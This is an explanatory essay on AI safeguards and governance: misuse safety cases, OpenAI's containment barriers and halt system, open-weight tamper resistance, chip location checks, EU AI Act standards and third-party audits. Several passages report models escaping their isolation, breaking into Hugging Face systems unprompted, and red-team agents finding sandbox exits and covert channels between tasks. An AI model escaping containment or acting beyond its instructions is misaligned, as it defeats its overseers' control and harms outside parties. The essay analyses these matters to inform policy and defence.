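*An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, proposes a way to estimate risk from testers' work. The developer measures how much effort testers need to evade the safeguards, then estimates how many would-be wrongdoers that effort would deter.

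Suppose 1,000 people want help that an AI system is designed to refuse, and 900 of them would give up within an hour, 90 within a week, and 10 never. If the safeguard takes 10 minutes to defeat, most of the 1,000 will get through. If it takes seven hours, all of the 900 and some of the 90 will give up. The 10 who never give up, who may be the most dangerous, will eventually succeed. If one of them publishes the method, everyone else can use it within minutes until the developer fixes the flaw. Fast repair therefore matters about as much as the safeguard's original strength.

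### OpenAI's attempt to contain its own models

Unlike a car or a boiler, an AI agent can look for a way around its own guardrails. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and had reduced some safeguards to see their full capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

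OpenAI then rebuilt its research systems and described the result in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. The company relies on different guardrails at each stage of a model's life, as reported in 日本時事新聞's Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, it depends mainly on containment and monitoring because it does not think training can yet reliably prevent harm.

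OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Kitson (2026) explains in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that they use a stored version of the web instead. Each model is also surrounded by three barriers. One limits the model's permissions, another separates its work from the underlying computer, and the third cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet.

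OpenAI also has its strongest models attack these barriers. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the attacking agents found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. Finding such gaps in a test is much better than finding them in an accident, but continuing to find them is also a reason to doubt that all of them have been found.

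OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that OpenAI can use to stop the models if containment fails. It halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the computers that produce the output, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into the program. The delay, which OpenAI is trying to eliminate, arises because those computers store each permission to run for a short time instead of checking it continuously. If Control Room itself breaks down, the output stops, just as Otis's lift brake grips when the rope snaps.

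A halt that takes effect in 35 seconds is quick by human standards, but a large team of agents can produce a lot in that time. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem in 2026. If that many agents each wrote 30 words a second, they would write more than 10 million words before the halt took effect.

The limit also excludes the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. On 20 September an agent in training got limited internet access through a fault in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the job did not stop for another two and a half hours. A 35-second halt would have helped little if people spent most of that time deciding. OpenAI has since made the system stop a job automatically when it detects contact with the internet.

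These guardrails are expensive. OpenAI puts the compute cost of its new safety monitoring at 20%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, which also reports that the company's largest planned training run was on hold in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites two reasons for slowing down, the July break-in and early evidence that an upcoming model might reach the company's highest category of cyberattack capability. A company that bears these costs alone is in the same position as a DNA supplier that screens orders while its competitors don't.

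A model also becomes harder to contain as it becomes more useful. When OpenAI's staff start using a new model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's source code and internal messages. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk. From then on, the company relies more on the model's training, classifiers and monitoring. After public release, it also investigates accounts for signs of misuse. An offline model is much easier to contain, but few customers would want an assistant that can't reach their files or the web.

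OpenAI designed these measures, operates them and can change them. Few governments are ready to do similar work. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reducing risks, restricting permissions and controlling deployment. The same was true of arrangements for data, supply chains and open-source models.

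### When anyone can download the weights

Publishing a model's weights lets researchers study the model, companies adapt it, and hospitals run it without sending patients' records to anyone else. But anyone with a copy can also train away its refusals at little cost and run it without any classifier. The developer can't see what they do, close their account or repair a weakness in their copy. Hyundai and Kia could write to owners and offer a better lock, but nobody has a list of everyone who holds a copy of a model.

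Davies reports that models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. The UK AI Security Institute cites outside estimates that the best downloadable models trailed the best closed models in ability by four to eight months in late 2025. A safeguard on a closed model may therefore restrict access to a capability for less than a year before a downloadable model offers a similar one without the safeguard.

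Researchers have tried to make safeguards that survive further training. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues simulated attacks while training a model and rewarded it for keeping its safeguards afterwards. The safeguards survived many of the attacks in their tests. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, then showed that small changes to the test could make such protection look much stronger or weaker than it was.

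Removing dangerous material from the training data has given more promising results. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove documents related to biological weapons. To see whether the protection would last, they then trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens (pieces of words) about the missing subject, or about as much text as a few thousand books. The filtered models resisted learning the subject more than ten times as well as models with earlier kinds of safeguards, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

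This is a real advance, since an attacker who could once remove a safeguard cheaply would have to gather a great deal of specialised text and pay for training. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the request, for example with a search tool. They were also small by current standards, and a larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the general biology still in its training data. The UK AI Security Institute considers it unclear how precisely developers can target the method. It would also be poorly suited to preventing cyberattacks, because breaking into a program takes much the same knowledge as writing and repairing one.

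### Limits built into chips

Chips could still be a point of control even after a model's weights are published. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the best ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. A feature built into these chips could reach almost every large AI developer.

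A location check could show whether a chip had gone to a country to which the United States bans its export. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes a time t, the chip can be no further away than

d = ct / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply and make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem nearer without extracting the key or placing another device with the same key close to the server.

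On its own, this check only monitors the owner. A usage limit is a full guardrail because the chip would count its calculations and stop after a set number unless it received a new signed licence. If each licence lasted about 30 days, a stolen chip would be useless within a month.

Location checks are closer to adoption than usage limits, which were still mostly a research proposal in December 2025. In May 2025 members of both parties in Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location checks on advanced chips for export. The White House recommended exploring the idea in its July 2025 AI plan. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built location software that customers could choose to install.

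Nvidia has strongly opposed compulsory "kill switches", arguing that hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. In July 2025, Chinese regulators questioned the company over suspected hidden controls in its chips, which it denied having. The objection is reasonable, because anyone who holds or steals the key to the licences could shut down a hospital or a foreign competitor. Fear of such a switch also gives other countries a reason to buy chips elsewhere or make their own, which would weaken the bottleneck.

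Chip controls would limit the training of new models more than the use of existing ones. Millions of chips already in data centres lack these controls, and running a downloaded model takes far fewer chips than training it did. Usage limits also can't easily block work on a biological weapon while allowing work on a cure for a disease, because the chip is only performing calculations in either case. Such limits are best suited to rules about who may run very large amounts of computation, and where.

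### The dispute over where controls belong

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that looking for safety inside the model is usually a mistake. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model writing the email has no access to, so the model would have to refuse to write any emails in order to prevent all phishing emails.

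They make a similar argument about disinformation. Even a model that never wrote anything false could summarise true news stories, and someone else could then add misleading context. They therefore want most defences placed where attackers use the model's output. For example, email scanners and lists of dangerous websites work against phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so a model should refuse to make them. They also think that companies hosting models should watch for misuse, because a company can tell much more about a user's purpose from hundreds of requests than from any single one.

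Their case is strongest for general skills such as writing emails, and later evidence has weakened it for biology. In 2024 they wrote that information on pathogens was readily available online, and that the hard part was the laboratory work. But the UK AI Security Institute later found that non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Models were also up to 90 per cent better than human experts at helping to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out, so the experiment does not show how many more people could make a weapon, but it does suggest that a model-level guardrail could withhold useful help.

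The July break-in at Hugging Face exposed another limit of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The model's own actions caused the harm, and no user with a hidden purpose was involved. Better security at Hugging Face might have prevented the break-in, but so might better containment at OpenAI, a single company with full control of the model. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse and recognised that their argument applied less strongly to other failures.

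Defenders of model-level guardrails also point out that a few developers are easier to reach than everyone who uses AI. This is Weinberg's argument about the number of decisions, with much the same strengths and weaknesses. One company can change a model for hundreds of millions of users in a day, while downstream defences require every bank, laboratory and email provider to act. Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour those defences, admit that they place a large burden on the rest of society. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A conceptual model to guide AI risk governance strategies* records the argument that developers can prevent some harmful outputs most efficiently while making the model, though it finds many of the criticisms of this approach compelling.

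*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a May 2024 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, sensibly argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or place where people use it. Deciding which belong where is hard, but the test results above suggest considering whether harmful requests look different from harmless ones. Classifiers protect best when they do, as with many requests about pathogens, and are nearly useless when the two look the same, as with emails.

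Jamie Bernardi and colleagues raise a different objection in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They argue that limiting which models companies develop and how those models spread becomes less practical as the number of capable developers grows, and also blocks beneficial uses. Suppose training a model with some dangerous capability costs $100 million, and the cost falls by two-thirds each year. After four years it would be about $1.2 million. A government that once had to regulate five companies might then have to regulate thousands of organisations, some of them abroad or in hiding.

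They therefore urge societies to adapt by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them or repairing the damage. Against AI-assisted cyberattacks, for example, companies can fix their software faster and keep backups. Educated Guesswork's *AI security policy* reaches a similar conclusion. It calls guardrails on hosted models modestly effective, but considers it impractical to stop sophisticated users because they can run an open model without guardrails.

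Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to limits on development. The UK AI Security Institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and the point when it becomes cheaply available. Guardrails on the leading models lengthen this buffer, which gives defenders more time to prepare. Weinberg said that technological fixes buy time in the same way, and the time gained from guardrails is just as easily wasted. If open models follow in four to eight months, defenders may have long enough to repair a widely used program, but they will not have long enough to develop and distribute most vaccines.

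OpenAI has asked governments to place security duties on developers, companies that host models, companies that build products on them, and users. Spreading the duties makes sense where each group controls something the others can't, though OpenAI also has an interest in sharing the responsibility. The July incident is a reason to put the heaviest duties on developers, because only they can contain a model before its release.

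## AI standards in force and who writes them

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, states most of AI developers' duties in broad terms. A company that sells a "high-risk" AI system, such as software for ranking job applicants or running a power grid, has to manage the risks, use suitable data and let people oversee the system. The Act doesn't specify how much testing is required or how many errors are acceptable, and private standards bodies are writing much of that detail.

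### From a legal duty to a technical standard

The process starts with a written request from the European Commission, the EU's executive. In May 2023, before the Act had passed, the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards on ten subjects: risk management, datasets, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (checking that a system meets the rules).

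CEN and CENELEC bring together national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Experts from companies, universities, trade unions and other groups join through their national body. Seven Commission officials attend as observers and can point out where a draft departs from the Act, but they don't write it or vote on it. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. An annex matches the standard's clauses to the articles of the Act they support.

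When a draft is ready, the national bodies collect public comments and then vote. The Commission reviews the final text and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, the law presumes that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers. Under this "presumption of conformity", the authorities have to prove that the company is breaking the law. A company may demonstrate compliance in another way, but it then loses that protection.

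EN 18286, on quality management, is the first standard to get through all these steps for the AI Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), CEN and CENELEC missed their April 2025 deadline and its extension to August. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes exceptional measures their boards adopted that October. A small group of experts already active on JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts. If the public comments on a draft were favourable, CEN and CENELEC could skip the final vote and leave any remaining comments for the next edition.

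The public could comment on EN 18286 from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Lumenova AI, which sells software for managing AI compliance. The revised text then went through formal approval, and CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, the standard took legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision to cite it. The whole process took about 41 months.

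### What EN 18286 requires

A company that follows EN 18286 must set up a quality management system and keep it up to date. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents this as a framework for governance, documentation and control over the whole life of an AI product. The standard supports Article 17 of the Act, which lists 13 things a company must put in writing, including procedures for design and testing, data management, risk management, monitoring after sale, reporting of serious incidents, and a clear account of who is responsible for what.

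Suppose a company's hiring software recommends 30 per cent of the men who apply and 15 per cent of the women. A good quality management system ensures that somebody tests for such a gap, records it and decides what to do about it, but it doesn't set a limit on the gap. EN 18286 is therefore a management-based standard. A company could keep excellent records of software that treats women unfairly, just as some American meat plants followed incomplete safety plans exactly.

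Some of the people who write these standards recognise the problem. *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, quotes Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21. He found it unsatisfactory that standards bodies tend to focus more on process than outcome, because this makes outcomes harder to enforce. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in standard-setting, warned that a company can meet every requirement while the harm remains.

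According to the European Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, a standard should include reproducible tests and set requirements for the product instead of for a company's competence or resources. EN 18286 sets requirements for the company because Article 17 does. The first AI standard with legal effect in the EU is therefore mainly about how companies work and only indirectly about what their AI systems do.

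Under the Act, companies will assess most high-risk systems themselves. Face recognition and other biometric systems need an outside assessor unless the company has fully applied harmonised standards that cover the requirements. Once all the standards exist, they could therefore reduce outside checking.

### Late standards and postponed duties

In October 2026, EN 18286 was the only one of the requested standards that CEN and CENELEC had finished. The standard on risk management, prEN 18228, matters more for safety, but it is still a draft, as the prefix "pr" indicates. It supports Article 9 of the Act, which requires a company to reduce risks until what remains is "acceptable". The Act doesn't define the word, so prEN 18228 will have to set a level, explain how to derive one, or let each company choose its own.

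The EU postponed the duties partly because the standards were missing. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied. The rules for systems used in areas such as hiring and policing will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The rules for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. No company has to meet Article 17 yet, although a harmonised standard for doing so exists.

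Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement only gained time. The first claim is open to dispute, but the second is fair. Some postponement was reasonable because companies could hardly follow standards that had not been written yet. But it also means that companies that dislike the rules benefit when drafting runs late, and these companies can send experts to the drafting committee. There is no good evidence that any of them deliberately slowed the work.

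The Act allows the Commission to bypass the committee and write its own "common specifications" when standards are late or inadequate. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards fell short. It preferred to consider guidance, which it can produce faster but gives companies no presumption of conformity.

### The code for general-purpose models

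The high-risk rules mostly depend on what people use a system for. A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and adds safety duties for those that pose a "systemic risk". As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for these models. The harmonised standards in preparation therefore cover uses such as hiring and policing, rather than the models that might one day help someone make a biological weapon or escape their developer's control.

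For those models the Commission relies on a code of practice that independent experts drafted and published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Most leading Western developers signed, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing doesn't create a presumption of conformity. A developer that refuses to sign still has to obey the Act and can be asked to explain how.

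The code is management-based too. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses a commitment about who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The company must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and giving assurance that the arrangements work. For example, a board committee might oversee the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, a senior manager might own it, a risk officer might monitor that manager's work, and an internal auditor might check all three. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture".

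An official can easily check whether somebody holds each job, but would find it much harder to check whether a culture is healthy or whether a risk officer who objects to a profitable release would win the argument. Boeing also had people responsible for certifying the 737 MAX, and some of them knew about the problem.

### Developers' own frameworks and ISO/IEC 42001

The code also requires a developer to write a safety framework and explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published such frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind in 2024. These frameworks typically set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. For example, if tests show that a model could give a novice real help with a biological weapon, the company promises to have certain protections in place before releasing the model.

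A threshold of this kind resembles a performance standard because a test result triggers a duty, but the test measures how dangerous a model is, not how well the protections work. The developer also chooses the test, the threshold and the protections, and can revise all of them. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company may understandably want that freedom, but the standard could then weaken just when another developer has increased the risk.

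In 2025, California passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish such a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law leaves most of the framework's content to the developer, so a company that promises less can comply more easily.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, published in December 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Any organisation that develops or uses AI can hire a certification firm to check whether it meets the standard. The certificate covers the organisation's policies, roles, records and reviews, but doesn't certify that a particular model is safe.

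The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for Article 17 of the AI Act, partly because the standard and the Act define risk differently. In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which might include its profits or reputation. Under the Act, risk combines the probability and severity of harm. Software that wrongly rejects disabled job applicants without anyone noticing might pose little risk to the employer's objectives but a great risk to the applicants. The decision caused a delay because JTC 21 had to write a new standard, but the difference between the definitions is large enough to justify it.

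### How few set a measurable result

| Standard or commitment | Position in early December 2026 | Kind | Does it set a measurable safety result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, quality management | In the Official Journal; the duty starts in December 2027 | Management-based | No |
| prEN 18228, risk management | Draft | Management-based | The Act sets no level of acceptable risk |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Management-based | Each developer sets its own limits |
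| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | Management-based | No |
| Developers' safety frameworks | Mostly voluntary | Management-based, with some performance tests | Each developer sets its own thresholds |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Management-based | No |

Some of the standards still in preparation may be more concrete. The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, a design requirement that an inspector can check by looking at the logs. Accuracy and robustness are natural subjects for performance standards, but the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and requires the company to declare the measures it used and the results. A standard that works for medical scans may be useless for job applications, so JTC 21 would have difficulty setting one figure for both.

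New York City has come closer to a measured result for one use of AI. Since July 2023, it has required employers to get an independent audit before they use software that largely decides whom to hire or promote, and to publish the result. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group that the software selects most often. In the earlier example, the ratio for women is

15% / 30% = 0.5

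American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city requires employers to publish their ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 can comply with the audit rule, although it may be breaking other discrimination laws.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit results from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such software. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so outsiders can't tell who is breaking it.

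### The White House accord and the export controls

The United States has no national equivalent of the AI Act. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the timetable the companies and the government agreed in December.

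By 31 December 2026, each company is to have a team that monitors model safety, an outside auditor, and a public timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The companies are to have their internal standards about four months after signing the accord, a tenth of the time that the European standard EN 18286 took. But each company sets its own minimum, so the level of protection may differ across the six. The pledges are voluntary and carry no penalties. The companies may still keep them, because breaking a public promise to the White House would be embarrassing and might lead to a law.

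The government had used much stronger powers on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They did not return until 1 July. The Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* recounts this and argues that the administration now runs a licensing system in practice, although the president's order on AI disclaimed one.

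The accord sets out what companies should do but doesn't penalize those that refuse. The export controls gave the government a severe penalty, but no general standard that every developer could follow. An export control order can stop a dangerous release within days, but developers can't tell what would make their next model acceptable, and officials can treat rival companies differently. The steamboat law of 1852 provided both a test that every boiler had to pass and government inspectors to enforce it, a combination that neither of the American AI measures has.

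### Who sits on the committee

Private drafting raises the question of whose interests the drafters serve. CEN and CENELEC don't publish the members of JTC 21, and their code of conduct limits what participants may reveal about each other. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other public pages and found 143 people who said they took part. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies (55 per cent in total), 23 came from universities and think tanks (16 per cent), and 13 came from civil society (9 per cent).

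Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American firms, including four each from Microsoft and IBM. Four worked for Huawei. More than half were European, though most European companies seemed to have only one person on the committee.

These figures come from people who advertise their committee work online, who may not be typical, and consultants and company staff have commercial reasons to advertise it. Companies alone made up 38 per cent, so the claim of a corporate majority also depends on counting consultants as industry. That choice is defensible, since consultants don't have to declare publicly who pays them, but outsiders can't check how many of them were working for AI companies.

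The investigation's interviews are more worrying than its totals. A multinational can join several national delegations through its local offices. One expert described an apparent consensus among people from seven countries who turned out to have the same manager. Committees also often start with an empty page and ask for contributions, so a firm can offer its existing internal policy as the first draft. The closer the final standard is to that policy, the less the firm has to change.

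Most of these accounts come from critics or anonymous sources, and they don't show that companies weakened any particular clause. Industry experts don't always weaken safety standards, either. Boilermakers helped write the American boiler code, but so did an engineer from the insurance industry, which wanted fewer explosions. The groups on JTC 21 with the strongest reason to want strict rules, such as consumer bodies and trade unions, have much less money than the technology companies.

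Consumer and small-business groups do have some influence. ANEC, which represents consumers, has had experts working on EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). An association of small businesses leads the working group on quality and risk management. EU operating grants to ANEC average about €1.37 million a year, but that has to cover standards for every kind of product, and a large technology company could spend as much on a few senior engineers.

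### The Commission's reply and the Ombudsman's decision

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, make consultants name their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests. The complaint relied partly on two rulings by the EU's highest court. In 2016 the court held that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and in 2024 it ruled that the public interest required the release of harmonised standards requested by an American open-access campaigner.

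The Commission replied in February 2026 that writing technical rules takes industry expertise and that companies are the main users of those rules. If JTC 21 adopted the conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's own expert groups, no AI provider could take part. This is a good objection to excluding companies, but a rule could still require experts to declare their employers and clients. That would keep the expertise and let the public judge the advice.

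The Commission argued that drafts and minutes fall outside the 2024 ruling because a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. It also argued that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. That may be correct in law, but it means that, while people can comment during the enquiry, they get a right to see the text only after the committee has made the hard choices.

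The Commission also disputed the claim that industry dominates, citing a March 2025 survey of JTC 21 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Yet it had earlier told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants". Both statements could be true if the membership had changed or if many of the independents were consultants. The Commission admitted that it had no official statistics, and outsiders can't access the platform that holds the survey results. A public list of members would settle most of this dispute.

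In April 2026 Anjinho wrote to the Commission's president that important questions about transparency remained, according to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026). She asked whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards bodies more open.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November. Her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises the decision. She found no maladministration because the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of their work before approving it, and was trying to involve civil society more. But she stressed that the procedures should be transparent and suggested ways for the Commission to encourage this.

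Both sides can claim something from Anjinho's decision. She was judging the Commission's conduct, not that of CEN and CENELEC, so the decision doesn't show that the drafting is balanced. Her suggestions don't bind the Commission, which says the internal rules of private standards bodies are their own affair. The Commission's strongest power, refusing to cite a standard, is a serious threat, but using it would delay the rules again.

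### Who checks the companies

The American accord relies heavily on outside auditors, whom the companies choose and pay. The timetable is also a problem, because each company is to hire its auditor by 31 December but does not need its internal standards until a month later, so at first the auditor may have nothing definite to check against. After that, the auditor could confirm that a company had followed its own rules even if those rules were weak. According to Stan, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

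Under the EU code, developers of models with systemic risk should let independent outsiders evaluate those models. A developer may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer has looked for a qualified evaluator without finding one. The second exception is realistic because few organisations can test the most capable models, but it also gives developers little reason to help new evaluators get started.

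An accurate audit can still give customers the wrong impression about the parts of a product it didn't cover. In 2020 HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, hired a firm run by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil to audit the software. The company then announced that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. The technology-policy researcher Alex Engler pointed out that the audit had covered only one use of the software, a test for applicants early in their careers.

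O'Neil is a prominent critic of unaccountable algorithms, and her firm sells audits of them. Deloitte and Ernst & Young, which each have several people on JTC 21, also sell advice and assurance on AI, and companies such as Lumenova AI have more to sell when the rules are complicated. Their criticisms may still be right, since people who audit for a living know better than most how a client can limit what they see. But they would profit from compulsory audits, so their word isn't enough to show that audits reduce harm.

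Esther Duflo and colleagues provide better evidence in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), which describes an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, each factory chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. These auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while independent measurements put the true share at 59 per cent, so the auditors had missed or hidden almost nine violations in ten.

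For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers and the state regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, and the factories cut their pollution.

Governments could copy much of this for AI. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could choose the auditors and bar them from selling other services to the companies they audit. American law has barred financial auditors from selling most consulting services to their audit clients since the Enron scandal. Repeating the measurements would be harder. In Gujarat, a second team could test the same chimney and compare its reading with a legal limit, but two honest auditors could easily disagree about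 whether an AI company has a healthy risk culture.

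## Why standards are harder to write for advanced AI

Most current AI standards regulate how a company works because nobody yet knows how to specify and measure safe behaviour in a general-purpose model. Unbiased committees and honest auditors would not remove this difficulty. The uses of such a model are open-ended, testing cannot find very rare failures in time, some models can detect when they are being tested, and the technology changes faster than committees can write standards.

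### No fixed list of uses

Safety engineers usually start by writing down what a product is for, who will use it and under what conditions. That works for a program that only looks for tumours in X-rays, because a standard can limit the share of tumours it may miss. But the same chatbot may draft a contract, comment on a rash and operate somebody's computer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that most risk standards for AI, including ISO/IEC 42001, mainly address systems with a narrow purpose.

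Drafters also have to anticipate misuse, but Ziosi and colleagues consider the methods for doing so immature, and report that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically. What a model can do also depends on how people phrase their requests and which tools they connect to it. A model that passed every test could become more dangerous when a customer connects it to laboratory equipment, even if nobody has changed the model itself.

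A general standard for safe behaviour is a poor candidate for a technological fix under Sarewitz and Nelson's three rules. It fails the first rule because a model's training, unlike a vaccine, affects only some of the things that determine whether harm occurs. Harm also depends on the user's purpose, the connected tools and the victim's defences.

There is also no agreed measure of success, which their second rule calls for. If a model finds a flaw in a bank's software, it may be helping the bank or a thief, and experts could disagree about whether it should have answered. The third rule is to have a standardised technical core that researchers can keep improving. AI developers have one for making models more capable, since most use similar networks and training methods, but they have nothing as dependable for making models safe. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on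 how to manage the risks.

One reply is that a standard doesn't need to list every safe use, just as the crash standard for cars doesn't list the roads people may drive on. Drafters could name a few outcomes that a model must never help to cause, and leave medical or hiring software to the standards for those fields. Some guardrails do well on all three rules. For example, requiring that a model in training have no route to the internet directly blocks one path to harm. Engineers can check whether a message got out, and they have decades of experience isolating networks.

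This reply is convincing for containment but weaker for a model in public use, because drafters have to describe the forbidden outcomes in words. Even a rule that sounds exact, such as "Never help anyone make a biological weapon," leaves unclear whether the model should tell a vaccine researcher how a virus gets into human cells.

### How long a test would have to run

A regulator could instead set a maximum failure rate, as aviation regulators do, and let developers decide how to meet it. Someone would then have to show that a model met it. Suppose failures happen at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is

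P(no failure) = e^(−λT)

If T is long enough to make this chance 5 per cent, a clean test would be a surprise for any system that fails at a rate of λ or more. The tester can then say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is lower. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives

T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

To show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 hours, a tester needs to run it for about 3,000 hours, or four months, without a failure. Testing against aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would reduce that to 340 years. If one failure occurs during the test, the required time rises from 3/λ to about 4.7/λ, where λ is the maximum allowed failure rate.

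Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the same problem in terms of what a tester should believe. For a tester who starts with no other information, the chance that a system will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, but only about one chance in a million of reaching a billion. The strict limit isn't absurd, because, as Littlewood and Strigini note, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that meets it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

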